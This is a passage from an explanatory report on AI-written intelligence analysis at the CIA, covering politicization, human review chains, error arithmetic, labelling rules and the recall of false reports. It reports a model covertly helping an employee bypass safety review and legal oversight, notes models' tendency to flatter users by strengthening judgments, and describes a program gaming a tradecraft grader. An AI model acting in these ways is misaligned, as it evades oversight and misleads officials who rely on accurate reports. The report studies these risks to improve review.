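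The President's Intelligence Advisory Board identified the retracted reports in a review of hundreds from the past decade (CIA, 2026). An internal review led by Ellis also found that they fell short of standards. The agency released redacted versions of three, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) dates them to the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations, respectively. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that earlier administrations had mixed intelligence and politics "far too often" (The Signal, *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias*, 2026).

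Critics say the administration is the one applying political pressure. Former officials who reviewed the three reports found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft, according to *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026). Stabile also notes that the advisory board includes Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing intelligence on foreign interference in the 2016 election.

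Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under both Biden and Trump, describes more direct pressure in *What They Want to Hear*. In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States, and the council concluded that it had not. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. When he refused, Gabbard removed him. She later revoked the security clearances of 37 people, citing the politicization of intelligence.

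The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee accepts that some of its criticisms have substance. To "promote analytic objectivity", CIA (2025) released a review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference. The review found that the assessment was rushed and criticized the inclusion of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, over senior analysts' objections. But the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had already examined the assessment and endorsed it.

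Outsiders can read only three of the 19 products, so they cannot judge whether the rest were biased. The three also show how easily readers can mistake a choice of topic for a slanted conclusion. A report on contraceptive shortages may reflect what officials wanted to know at the time and still be sound. The evidence of pressure on analysts is stronger because the dismissals and revoked clearances are public, although the two sides disagree about the reasons.

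### Who controls the instructions

Replacing analysts with a model would not end this dispute, because people would still choose the question, the files and the instructions. The company that trains the model also shapes its general behavior. Engineers write the system prompt, standing instructions that the program adds to every request.

Most forms of politicization that Curlee describes could affect an AI-written report. Officials could demand a different conclusion by changing the system prompt, or hint at the desired answer through the questions they ask. Restricting which files the model can read would be a form of cherry-picking. Retaliation could still frighten the analysts who review the drafts, even though it would not affect the model.

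Even a harmless-looking instruction can change a model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and they traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". An instruction to avoid "politically charged framing" might look just as harmless but lead a model to soften its judgments on certain subjects.

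Changing a system prompt can also affect far more work than pressuring one analyst. Curlee recalls a general in Baghdad in 2005 who deleted a graph of rising attacks from her briefing, but she saw him do it and it changed only that briefing. A change to the system prompt could affect every report the program writes, without the analysts knowing.

In his April speech, Ellis said that the CIA would not let private companies dictate how it lawfully used their technology. Politico interpreted this as indirect criticism of Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company "woke". Limiting the companies' influence would leave agency leaders with more control, and they are part of the dispute over politicization. NSPM-11 forbids agencies from embedding ideological bias in AI, but the administration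 and its critics would probably disagree about what counts as bias.

The CIA has not said publicly who writes or approves its models' instructions. It could let analysts read them and could store the exact version used with each draft. If an analyst suspected that a line in the instructions had biased the port report, a reviewer could run the program several times with and without that line and compare the judgments.

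## Checking a draft before release

Before a report leaves the agency, someone has to check a model's draft for faulty citations, inflated probabilities and missing alternatives. The CIA already reviews its analysts' drafts for the same faults, but that review depends heavily on the author, so it works less well on a draft that no analyst wrote.

### The normal review chain

Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, drew on more than 30 years in intelligence to recommend three levels of review for every analytic product. The agency's practice may have changed since. With the other usual steps, the port report would go through these checks, though the order can vary:

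1. The analyst who wrote the draft checks it against the sources.
2. The analyst's supervisor, who knows the subject well, checks the facts, the source descriptions and the language.
3. A middle manager asks which assumptions the judgments depend on, what information is missing and whether the analyst has asked the right questions.
4. An office director or a senior officer's staff reads the draft as a non-expert would and asks the "dumb questions" that would not occur to an expert.
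5. Analysts in other offices and agencies comment on the draft, a step known as coordination.
6. Publications officers edit the text.
7. A releasing officer authorizes the agency to send the report to its readers.
8. After release, evaluators grade some products against ICD 203.

Petersen insists that editing and review are different tasks. A CIA publications officer told ACES, a society of editors, that officers in that job correct grammar, usage and punctuation and edit for bias. Reviewers question the evidence and the judgments. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office approves specific people to review content, accuracy and tradecraft, according to DHS (2023).

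This chain protects less against sourcing errors than its length suggests. Petersen holds the author and the first supervisor almost entirely accountable for facts and sources, because managers further up are unlikely to catch those mistakes. If a source says that a country is trying to acquire a technology and the draft says it has succeeded, a senior reader won't notice without opening the source. In the port report, probably only the author and the first supervisor would notice that the source described an order to deepen a berth, while the draft said the berth had been deepened.

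Coordination can change a judgment as well as its wording. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which Ratcliffe ordered, describes a meeting on 19 December 2016 at which officials went through the draft line by line. The draft had combined three Russian goals in one finding. Officials from the National Security Agency and a few others thought the evidence for one goal, helping Trump win, was too thin for high confidence. The drafters made that goal a separate judgment, and the National Security Agency eventually gave it only moderate confidence.

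Haste weakened the rest of that review. A formal assessment can take months, but the CIA's main authors had less than a week to write this one and less than two days to coordinate it. The agency later concluded that the deadline had probably led reviewers to focus on precise language and sourcing instead of improving the argument. The published assessment left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. An AI system could write a draft in minutes, but people would still need time to find an omission like that.

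ODNI requires each agency to run a program that grades its products, mainly against the ICD 203 standards, and to report on the program every year. ODNI also evaluates products itself and reports its findings to Congress.

### What changes when no analyst wrote the draft

| Check | Effect of an AI draft |
|---|---|
| Author's own check | Disappears, unless an analyst compares the draft with the sources and adopts it |
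| First supervisor | Has more to do, and may be the first person to open the sources |
| Higher managers | Can ask the same questions, but have no author to answer them |
| Coordination | Continues, but is less independent if other offices use the same model to comment |
| Editing | Shrinks, and awkward wording no longer hints at unclear thinking |
| Release | Continues, but without an author's assurance that the sources support the text |
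| Later grading | Has to inform the people who maintain the model's instructions as well as those who train analysts |

The missing author matters most when a reviewer has a question. Petersen wanted review to be "a dialogue not a decree". In his experience, "suggests" and "indicates" often introduce an analyst's pet theory, so reviewers should ask what else the evidence might suggest. An analyst asked this about the dredging can explain why they rejected the cargo explanation, mention a report they read but left out, or admit they never considered cargo ships.

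A model asked how it reached a judgment will give an answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the judgment. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) reports a discussion of this problem at the University of Virginia. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at Notre Dame, said that no AI system in government or industry could yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI added that models tend not to say when they don't know an answer.

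Models can often give sound arguments, so McAuliffe's claim is too broad if it means that they cannot. But a reviewer has to check those arguments against the documents, as well as the draft itself. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a reviewer who asks "Shouldn't this be 'very likely'?" may get a stronger judgment without any new evidence. It is safer to ask the model for the passage that supports a statement and then read that passage in the original document.

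Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that AI changes the reviewer's job even when an analyst is still the author. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, her article in the CIA's journal, she calls the model "a co-author of analytic reasoning" because it influences how analysts frame a problem before they reach a conclusion. Reviewers therefore have to judge work that mixes human and machine reasoning. Analysts short of time may accept the model's text uncritically, and junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgment.

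Pfaff wants agencies to mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts. She also recommends that they require dissent and alternative analysis, use several models, provide training in AI's limits, keep audit logs, and review any failures.

Her article makes an argument and does not report an experiment. She also suggests that language models cannot generate new knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a model solving open mathematical conjectures. Her case for recording prompts does not depend on that claim. If the recorded prompts show that the analyst asked the model only about submarines, a reviewer knows to look for other explanations. The loss of mentoring could eventually weaken review, since supervisors learn to recognize weak analysis partly by having their own drafts corrected.

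### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The results resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

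Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

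Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, their estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the researchers could not establish that. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Some participants may have trusted their first answer. A reviewer who did the same would delete true statements from a report, which can also mislead officials.

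Checking a figure against a document is closer to what a reviewer does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. In the port report, a wrong date would be much easier to catch than a sentence that presents a contractor's hope as a firm schedule.

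In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected made fewer corrections, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In an intelligence report, missing an error usually does more harm than rechecking a true statement. Reviewers should therefore be able to flag a doubtful sentence without rewriting it.

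CIA reviewers may do better than the participants in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts do tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that used experts in this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. None of these experiments tested intelligence officers checking AI-written prose against secret sources.

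Better models could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new model reduces the share of wrong statements in drafts from 5% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch only 25% of errors instead of 70%. The share of wrong statements in released reports would stay at 1.5%. An agency could detect this by planting known errors in test drafts and measuring how many its reviewers find.

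### What one or two reviewers can achieve

If each of the port report's 40 statements has the 5% chance of error used earlier, and errors are independent, the report has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors and the agency corrects all of those, the chance that a given statement is wrong and stays in the report is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The chance that at least one error remains is then 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%.

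If a second reviewer also catches 70% of errors, and misses errors independently of the first, the chance that any given statement contains an uncaught error falls to 0.0045. The chance that at least one error survives in the draft is then about 17%.

The 70% catch rate is an average, and the chance that an error survives review depends on the kind of error. If every error were a wrong digit and the reviewer did as well as Beck's participants, there would be a 30% chance that an error would survive a single review. If every error were conceptual, the chance would be 75%.

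Full independence is also unrealistic. If *m* is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a given error is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this relationship for pairs of AI models, but it applies to people as well. With *m* at 0.3, it gives these results for the port report:

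| Correlation between misses | Both miss a given error | At least one error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 32% |
| 1 (identical) | 30.0% | 45% |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer provides less than half the benefit of an independent one, and at a correlation of 1 the second review provides no benefit.

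Two reviewers can miss the same problems because both read the fluent draft before the sources, or because neither has access to a particular restricted file. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people who worked without them made more random ones. An agency could give the second reviewer the sources first and ask for their own answer about the port before showing them the draft. It could also have one reviewer check the citations while the other looks for missing evidence.

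### Using AI to compare drafts with the standards

Defense One reported that Ellis wants the planned AI coworkers to do some of this checking by comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. No account of the speech explains how they would do this or whether a person would review the result.

Some of ICD 203's requirements are easy for software to check. It can flag a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood term, a "could" in place of a probability, or a sourced statement without an endnote. This would leave reviewers more time for harder questions, such as whether the alternative explanation is plausible. But software cannot detect omitted evidence, such as the navy's cancelled order for mooring equipment, unless it also searches the agency's files.

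People do not agree perfectly when they grade against these standards either. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* found that ICD 203 ratings were "at least fairly reliable" and that novices' ratings correlated at least moderately with experts' judgments. Training could improve both considerably. An agency should compare an AI grader with several trained people, because any one of them may grade unusually.

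AI graders have had mixed results on other kinds of writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared them with human raters on tasks that included essays by language learners. Three low-cost language models matched the human score for an essay exactly only 14%, 15% and 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. In one of its two modes, Perplexity's Decider, a specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text, did about as well as the human raters. Exact agreement is a strict test, and the language models may have followed different unwritten conventions from the raters. Still, the results are a reason to test any grader on the agency's own products.

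Specialist reports may be harder to grade. Okada (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, studied reports by cybersecurity analysts and warned that general models may not match expert judgment because such reports depend on knowledge of the field. RAND has tested five ways of building AI graders, including using a single rubric and splitting the task into separate criteria. With separate criteria, a reviewer of the port report could at least see which standard the grader marked as failed.

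Finding mistakes is a different skill from giving a score. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and had two older open models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary request and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. They also gave 7 or more out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average score of 3.4. Current leading models would probably do much better, but *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems still struggled to find planted contradictions. Human raters thought about a third of those contradictions did not flow naturally with the surrounding sentences, which should have made them easier to spot.

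A narrower task may suit AI better. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that uses GPT-5 to look only for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations and logical contradictions, and then runs a second pass to remove false alarms. An agency could use the same design to check a draft's dates, quantities and internal consistency.

Automated grading also makes it easier to satisfy the standards only on paper. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", a concern that applies to human analysts too. A program that rewrites a draft until it passes could make this much worse. It might replace "could" with "probably" because the grader requires a term from the scale, even when the evidence doesn't support a probability above 55%. Officials who later saw a perfect score would trust the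 judgment more, although the rewrite had made it worse.

### When the writer and the checker share errors

An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong verdicts in which one of their specialized graders had been most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

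Checking a draft with models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% against 9.8%), and in another comparison it was slightly higher.

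In the port report, if two checkers each catch 70% of errors, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a surviving error from 28% to 25%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but raising each checker's catch rate to 80% lowers that chance to 18%. An agency choosing a second model should therefore consider first how many errors it catches, and then who made it. Adding more models is not a complete solution either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

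These calculations concern two checkers. The more basic problem with a model checking its own draft is that it may catch a far smaller share of the errors it has just made than of planted ones. If it catches only 30% of its own errors, the port report still has a 76% chance of containing at least one error.

Reviewers can find some shared errors by asking about opposite statements, even when nobody knows the right answer. They could ask both models separately whether the navy paid for the dredging and whether someone else did. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and reviewers can find the error only by reading the dredging contract.

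### Three ways to arrange review

An agency can have a person review every line of an AI-written report, review only part of it, or release it without human review. Ellis's assurance that people will make the "key decisions" is compatible with all three, because an officer can decide to release a report without reading it closely.

According to SCSP, McCool, the retired CIA executive, wants a human in the loop and objects to showing policymakers unrefined output, which would rule out some of these arrangements for that audience. His objection makes sense because officials, unlike analysts, usually can't open the sources when they receive a poor draft. But SCSP does not specify in its summary how much review a draft needs before policymakers see it.

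Line-by-line review suits analytic products that officials may use to make a high-stakes decision. At five minutes a statement, checking the port report would take a little over three hours, which is a reasonable delay for a forecast about the next year. The reviewer should also check the program's log for searches that found nothing. The main disadvantages are delay and reviewer fatigue, and an agency that produces thousands of AI reports could not review them all this way.

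Partial review suits large volumes of routine material, such as translations of local newspapers. A random sample can show how well the system works, but checking it does little to remove errors from any single report. If a reviewer checks ten of the port report's 40 statements and catches 70% of the errors in those ten, the report still has an 82% chance of containing at least one error. But if a careful check of 60 statements chosen at random from a week's output finds no errors, that is good evidence that the true error rate is below 5%.

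An AI checker can flag the statements most likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer reads only those. Suppose it flags 80% of the errors in the port report. If the reviewer recognizes 70% of the flagged errors, the chance that at least one error survives is 59%, higher than with a full review. If having less to read helps the reviewer recognize 90%, the chance falls to 43%, about the same as with one full review. The reviewer would not see the errors the checker misses, so the agency should add some unflagged statements to the reviewer's list.

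Releasing a report without review is easiest to defend when it goes only to analysts, who can open the originals and know that nobody has checked the report. Releasing an unreviewed report to an official makes sense only if waiting would do more harm than the review would prevent. One reviewer reduces the chance of an error in the port report from 87% to 45%, a drop of 42 percentage points. If any error would do the same harm, review is worthwhile as long as the delay does less than 42% of that harm. Review is clearly worthwhile for the yearlong forecast, but it might not be for a warning that armed submarines are leaving the port tonight.

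Even an urgent warning rarely depends on all 40 statements. A reviewer could spend five minutes checking the satellite image that shows the submarines leaving. The agency could then send the statement about the submarines immediately and the rest of the report after a full review.

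## Labelling and recalling a report

Readers of a released report see its text and endnotes but not the review behind them. Without a label, an official who receives the invented port assessment can't tell whether an analyst checked all 40 statements, ten of them or none. If someone later finds an error, the agency has to reach everyone who received the report and find everything others wrote using it.

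### What readers must be told

ODNI's main rule, in ICD 505, requires agencies to tell recipients of intelligence data, "such as through a watermark", when the agency's AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. Because the rule refers to data, it covers raw reports as well as analytic products. It also isn't limited to recipients outside the agency, so a trial document that circulated among CIA analysts might need a notice too.

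The directive does not define "substantially influenced". An AI coworker that corrected the grammar of the port assessment probably doesn't meet that test. One that proposed the main judgment does, even if an analyst then rewrote every sentence. The case is harder if a model chose which 30 of 400 documents the analyst read. The finished text would contain none of the model's words, but the choice of documents could have determined the conclusion.

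Agencies can leave out the notice when operations, the protection of sources and methods, or security "prevent notification". For example, a notice on a report for a foreign partner might reveal that the United States can automatically process a certain kind of intercepted message. A notice to a cleared US official seems less likely to endanger a source, especially now that Ellis has publicly announced an AI-generated report. ICD 505 does not specify who decides when the exception applies, and it does not expressly require agencies to record when they use it.

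The framework that accompanied NSM-25 in October 2024 had a narrower but firmer rule. It prohibited producing and disseminating reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs without sufficient warnings" to let readers recognize that AI was the only basis.

| | October 2024 framework | ICD 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Disseminated reports or analysis based only on AI outputs | Data that AI produced or substantially influenced |
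| Readers must get | A warning clear enough for them to recognize this | A notice, such as a watermark |
| Exceptions | None in the rule itself | Operations, sources and methods, security |
| Status in December 2026 | Withdrawn in June | Probably still in force |

The framework's rule applies only to text that rests "solely" on AI, so an agency could avoid it by having a person contribute something to the report. ICD 505 prevents this, but its exceptions create a different loophole.

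NSPM-11 withdrew this prohibition and, as EPIC noted, put no comparable framework in its place. No public rule has replaced the prohibition since, though the intelligence agencies' own risk management framework may still contain a copy of it.

The withdrawal matters most for free public chatbots. If an officer uses one unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, ICD 505 exempts it from the notice rule but not from the framework's use restrictions. Without the framework's prohibition, an officer could have the chatbot summarize local newspapers about the port and send out the summary with no label. This gap should affect only unclassified material, since officers may not put secrets into a public chatbot.

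It is not public whether the CIA's report carried a label. Both rules were in force when the agency generated it. If AI produced the report as autonomously as Politico suggested and the CIA disseminated it, the framework required a warning. If the report was only "AI-assisted", as SCSP wrote, the agency probably had to follow ICD 505 and could have used an exception.

### How readers respond to labels

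*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examined how to explain AI's role in intelligence to senior officials. It recommended that assessments stay understandable to readers with no technical background, with details of the system's performance and limits available on request. It also proposed short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. The study predates AI systems that can research and write a whole report, but the layered approach still makes sense, because an official who has ten minutes to read the port assessment won't read a model's test results, though someone on the official's staff might.

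Experiments with the public suggest that a bare "AI-generated" label works poorly. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers traced the effect to participants' assumption that AI had done all the work unsupervised. If officials assume the same, a label on the port assessment could lead them to discount a judgment that an analyst had carefully checked.

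Labels may not affect other readers at all. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants believed the label about who had written the argument, but it made no significant difference to how much the argument changed their views. This result may differ from the headline study's because an argument gives readers reasons to evaluate, while a headline gives them little to judge except its origin. An analytic product is closer to an argument, so a label alone may not make officials more careful with it.

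Labelling can also discourage honesty about AI use. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still if someone else exposed it. An analyst who doesn't expect to be caught therefore has a reason not to disclose AI use, so an agency would do better to have its software add the label automatically.

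None of these experiments involved officials reading secret assessments, and secrecy could change the result. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found that people rated foreign policy information as better when they believed it had been secret. ICD 505 could unintentionally strengthen that effect, because if an AI system might reveal secret data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of all that data. An official could then receive a summary marked top secret that draws only on local newspaper articles about the port.

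### A more useful label

"Produced with AI" would satisfy ICD 505 but give the port assessment's readers little to act on. This version would help them more:

"An AI system selected the documents and wrote this assessment. An analyst compared all 40 statements with their sources and set the confidence levels. No analyst reached the five judgments independently. The system could not open two restricted files on the port."

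The first sentence keeps readers from underestimating the AI's role, and the second keeps them from assuming that nobody checked its work. The last two give an official specific questions to ask before acting. The label would have to be accurate and specific, because "reviewed by an analyst" could mean that someone spent three hours with the sources or only glanced at the first page.

Detail in the labels will matter more as AI use spreads. If every analyst soon has an AI coworker, nearly every product will be "substantially influenced" by AI and carry the same notice, so the notice will no longer help readers tell products apart.

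The label also has to stay with the report's content when people reuse it. A briefer may read out one judgment without the label, or another analyst may omit it when quoting the assessment in a new product. Putting the label in the source descriptor would help, because ICD 206 already requires analysts who cite an intelligence source to take its descriptor from the original document.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

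A case from the US military, not the CIA, shows what can happen when readers don't know that AI helped write a report. A human analyst used AI to help write the report, then circulated it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, revealed that the report had spread through the military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

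The analyst worked for the US military's Special Operations Command. The information about the ship's cargo manifest came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst asked a chatbot to assess the information. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo.

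Next, the analyst had AI rewrite the answer in the format of an official intelligence report, which went out across the military. This step probably did as much damage as the first, because the claim no longer looked like a chatbot's answer. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) noted that military decision-makers usually treat the standard format as reliable.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter less if, as a former senior official told CNN, the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

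Four people familiar with the episode told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned that the analyst had used a chatbot and found the error. The published accounts do not explain what prompted them to look.

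Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither appears to have commented publicly since. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese academics but no government response. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said that AI's advantages for the military bring risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

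The later news stories all retell CNN's, so they don't independently confirm it. CNN's sources were anonymous, and one of them supplied both of the most dramatic quotations, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. But several sources described the preparations, and the Pentagon has not denied the story, so the main events are fairly credible. The claim about war is one person's opinion. The claim that such AI errors have happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies also comes from a single source and includes no numbers.

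The accounts don't mention a label. Officials learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the intelligence, so either the report had no label or they missed it. It is also unclear whether ICD 505 required one. The directive covers the intelligence agencies and any other bodies that the president or the director of national intelligence designates, and federal law does not list Special Operations Command among the intelligence agencies. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output.

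From a label, the first reader could have learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and could then have asked a person to check the manifest before the aircraft took off. The label would not have shown that the identification was wrong.

### How an agency recalls false intelligence

Once officials knew the report about the ship was false, somebody had to tell its other readers. It is not publicly known whether the military sent them a correction. The agencies' detailed recall instructions are also not public, but the main steps are clear from past cases.

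Suppose the CIA discovers that the port employee never saw the order to deepen Berth Six. The agency that issued his report first sends a notice to everyone who received it:

"CIA recalls report 4471 of 9 March 2026. The source did not see the order he described. Do not use or cite this report. Review any product that relies on it."

If the agency concludes that the source invented other reports too, it can issue a burn notice, which warns recipients not to trust him at all. A smaller mistake, such as a mistranslated date, needs only a corrected version.

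Analysts then look for products that used the report and decide whether their judgments still hold. In the matrix of competing hypotheses for the port, two of the five items came from the employee. With those two removed, the submarine base and cargo explanations each have one item against them, and deception has none. Counting items is a crude test, but analysts can no longer justify "probably" without new evidence. The agency should therefore reissue the assessment, explain what changed, and tell any official who has already acted on it.

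Affected products get harder to find as other products cite them. If three products cite the employee's report and three more cite each of those, 12 products depend on it, but a search for the report's number may find only the first three. ICD 206's preference for citing the most original source helps, because one search would find all 12 products if they cited the employee's report directly.

Some copies of a claim don't cite the report it came from. An official may have heard the claim in a briefing, or an allied service may have put it in its own report. If the allied report later reaches the CIA, it can look like independent confirmation of a claim the agency has withdrawn.

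### Curveball

The best-known recall in recent US intelligence involved an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that the agency had disseminated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. US officers had almost no direct contact with him. The recall came more than a year after the war began, and the false reporting had helped to justify that war.

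The October 2002 estimate relied heavily on Curveball for its claim about mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the invasion began the following month. CIA officers did not interview Curveball until March 2004. The agency recalled his reporting that May, and in 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

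By then his claims had influenced how analysts interpreted other evidence. When US forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq in 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly called them mobile biological weapons plants, partly because they resembled what Curveball had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used in weather balloons. To correct that mistake, someone had to examine the trailers again without his description in mind, because deleting his reports from the analysis would not have been enough.

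Even a prompt notice can fail. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a second source on the laboratories, whom an Iraqi exile group had introduced, was a fabricator. His information still went into the October estimate and Powell's speech, because the people preparing them either did not receive the warning or did not take it in. A notice works only if analysts see it when they open the original report, which may be months after the notice was sent.

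### What an AI-written report adds

When a statement in an AI-written report proves false, the agency first has to find out whether the source or the system was at fault. If the source lied, the agency follows the ordinary recall process. It must also remove the recalled report from the files the model can search, or link the recall notice to the report so that the model can't retrieve it without the notice. Otherwise the model may cite the false claim again in a later assessment. The agency must treat the model's own faulty reports the same way, because the model could later retrieve them and use them as evidence.

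If the system caused the error, the source may be sound, but other reports may be wrong too. A model that misreads a ship's manifest, unlike an analyst who makes that mistake once, may have misread every manifest in that format since its last update, for every analyst who asked. The agency would have to check all the reports that relied on those readings, including ones nobody has complained about.

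Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare fault. Suppose the system has written 2,000 reports since the update and the fault affects 1% of them, or 20 reports. A random sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The agency would need to check about 300 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it would still have to find the other faulty reports.

If the program's logs record the model version and instructions behind each report, the agency can narrow its search to reports in which the faulty version identified cargo from a manifest. Reviewers can then compare those reports with the original documents. They can also run the same documents through a corrected system and look for different answers.

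One rerun can't rule out a fault in the old system, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the model misreads a manifest in three runs out of ten, a single rerun will miss the fault 70% of the time. Ten reruns have a 97% chance of reproducing it at least once.

Other agencies may use the same model. ICD 505's registry of models should help identify those agencies, but it would not list the reports each model wrote. The directive also requires agencies to notify the intelligence community's chief AI officer of unexpected changes to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. That duty would apply if the CIA had to shut down a shared model, but might not if it had only found an error in one report.

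ODNI also requires each agency to have a process for responding to inaccurate AI outputs. The process must include telling users how to give feedback, correcting poor performance where needed and making any required oversight reports. The provision does not expressly require the agency to warn people who have already read the output. An agency could comply with it by fixing the model and reporting the fault to its overseers, even if the false report stayed in circulation.

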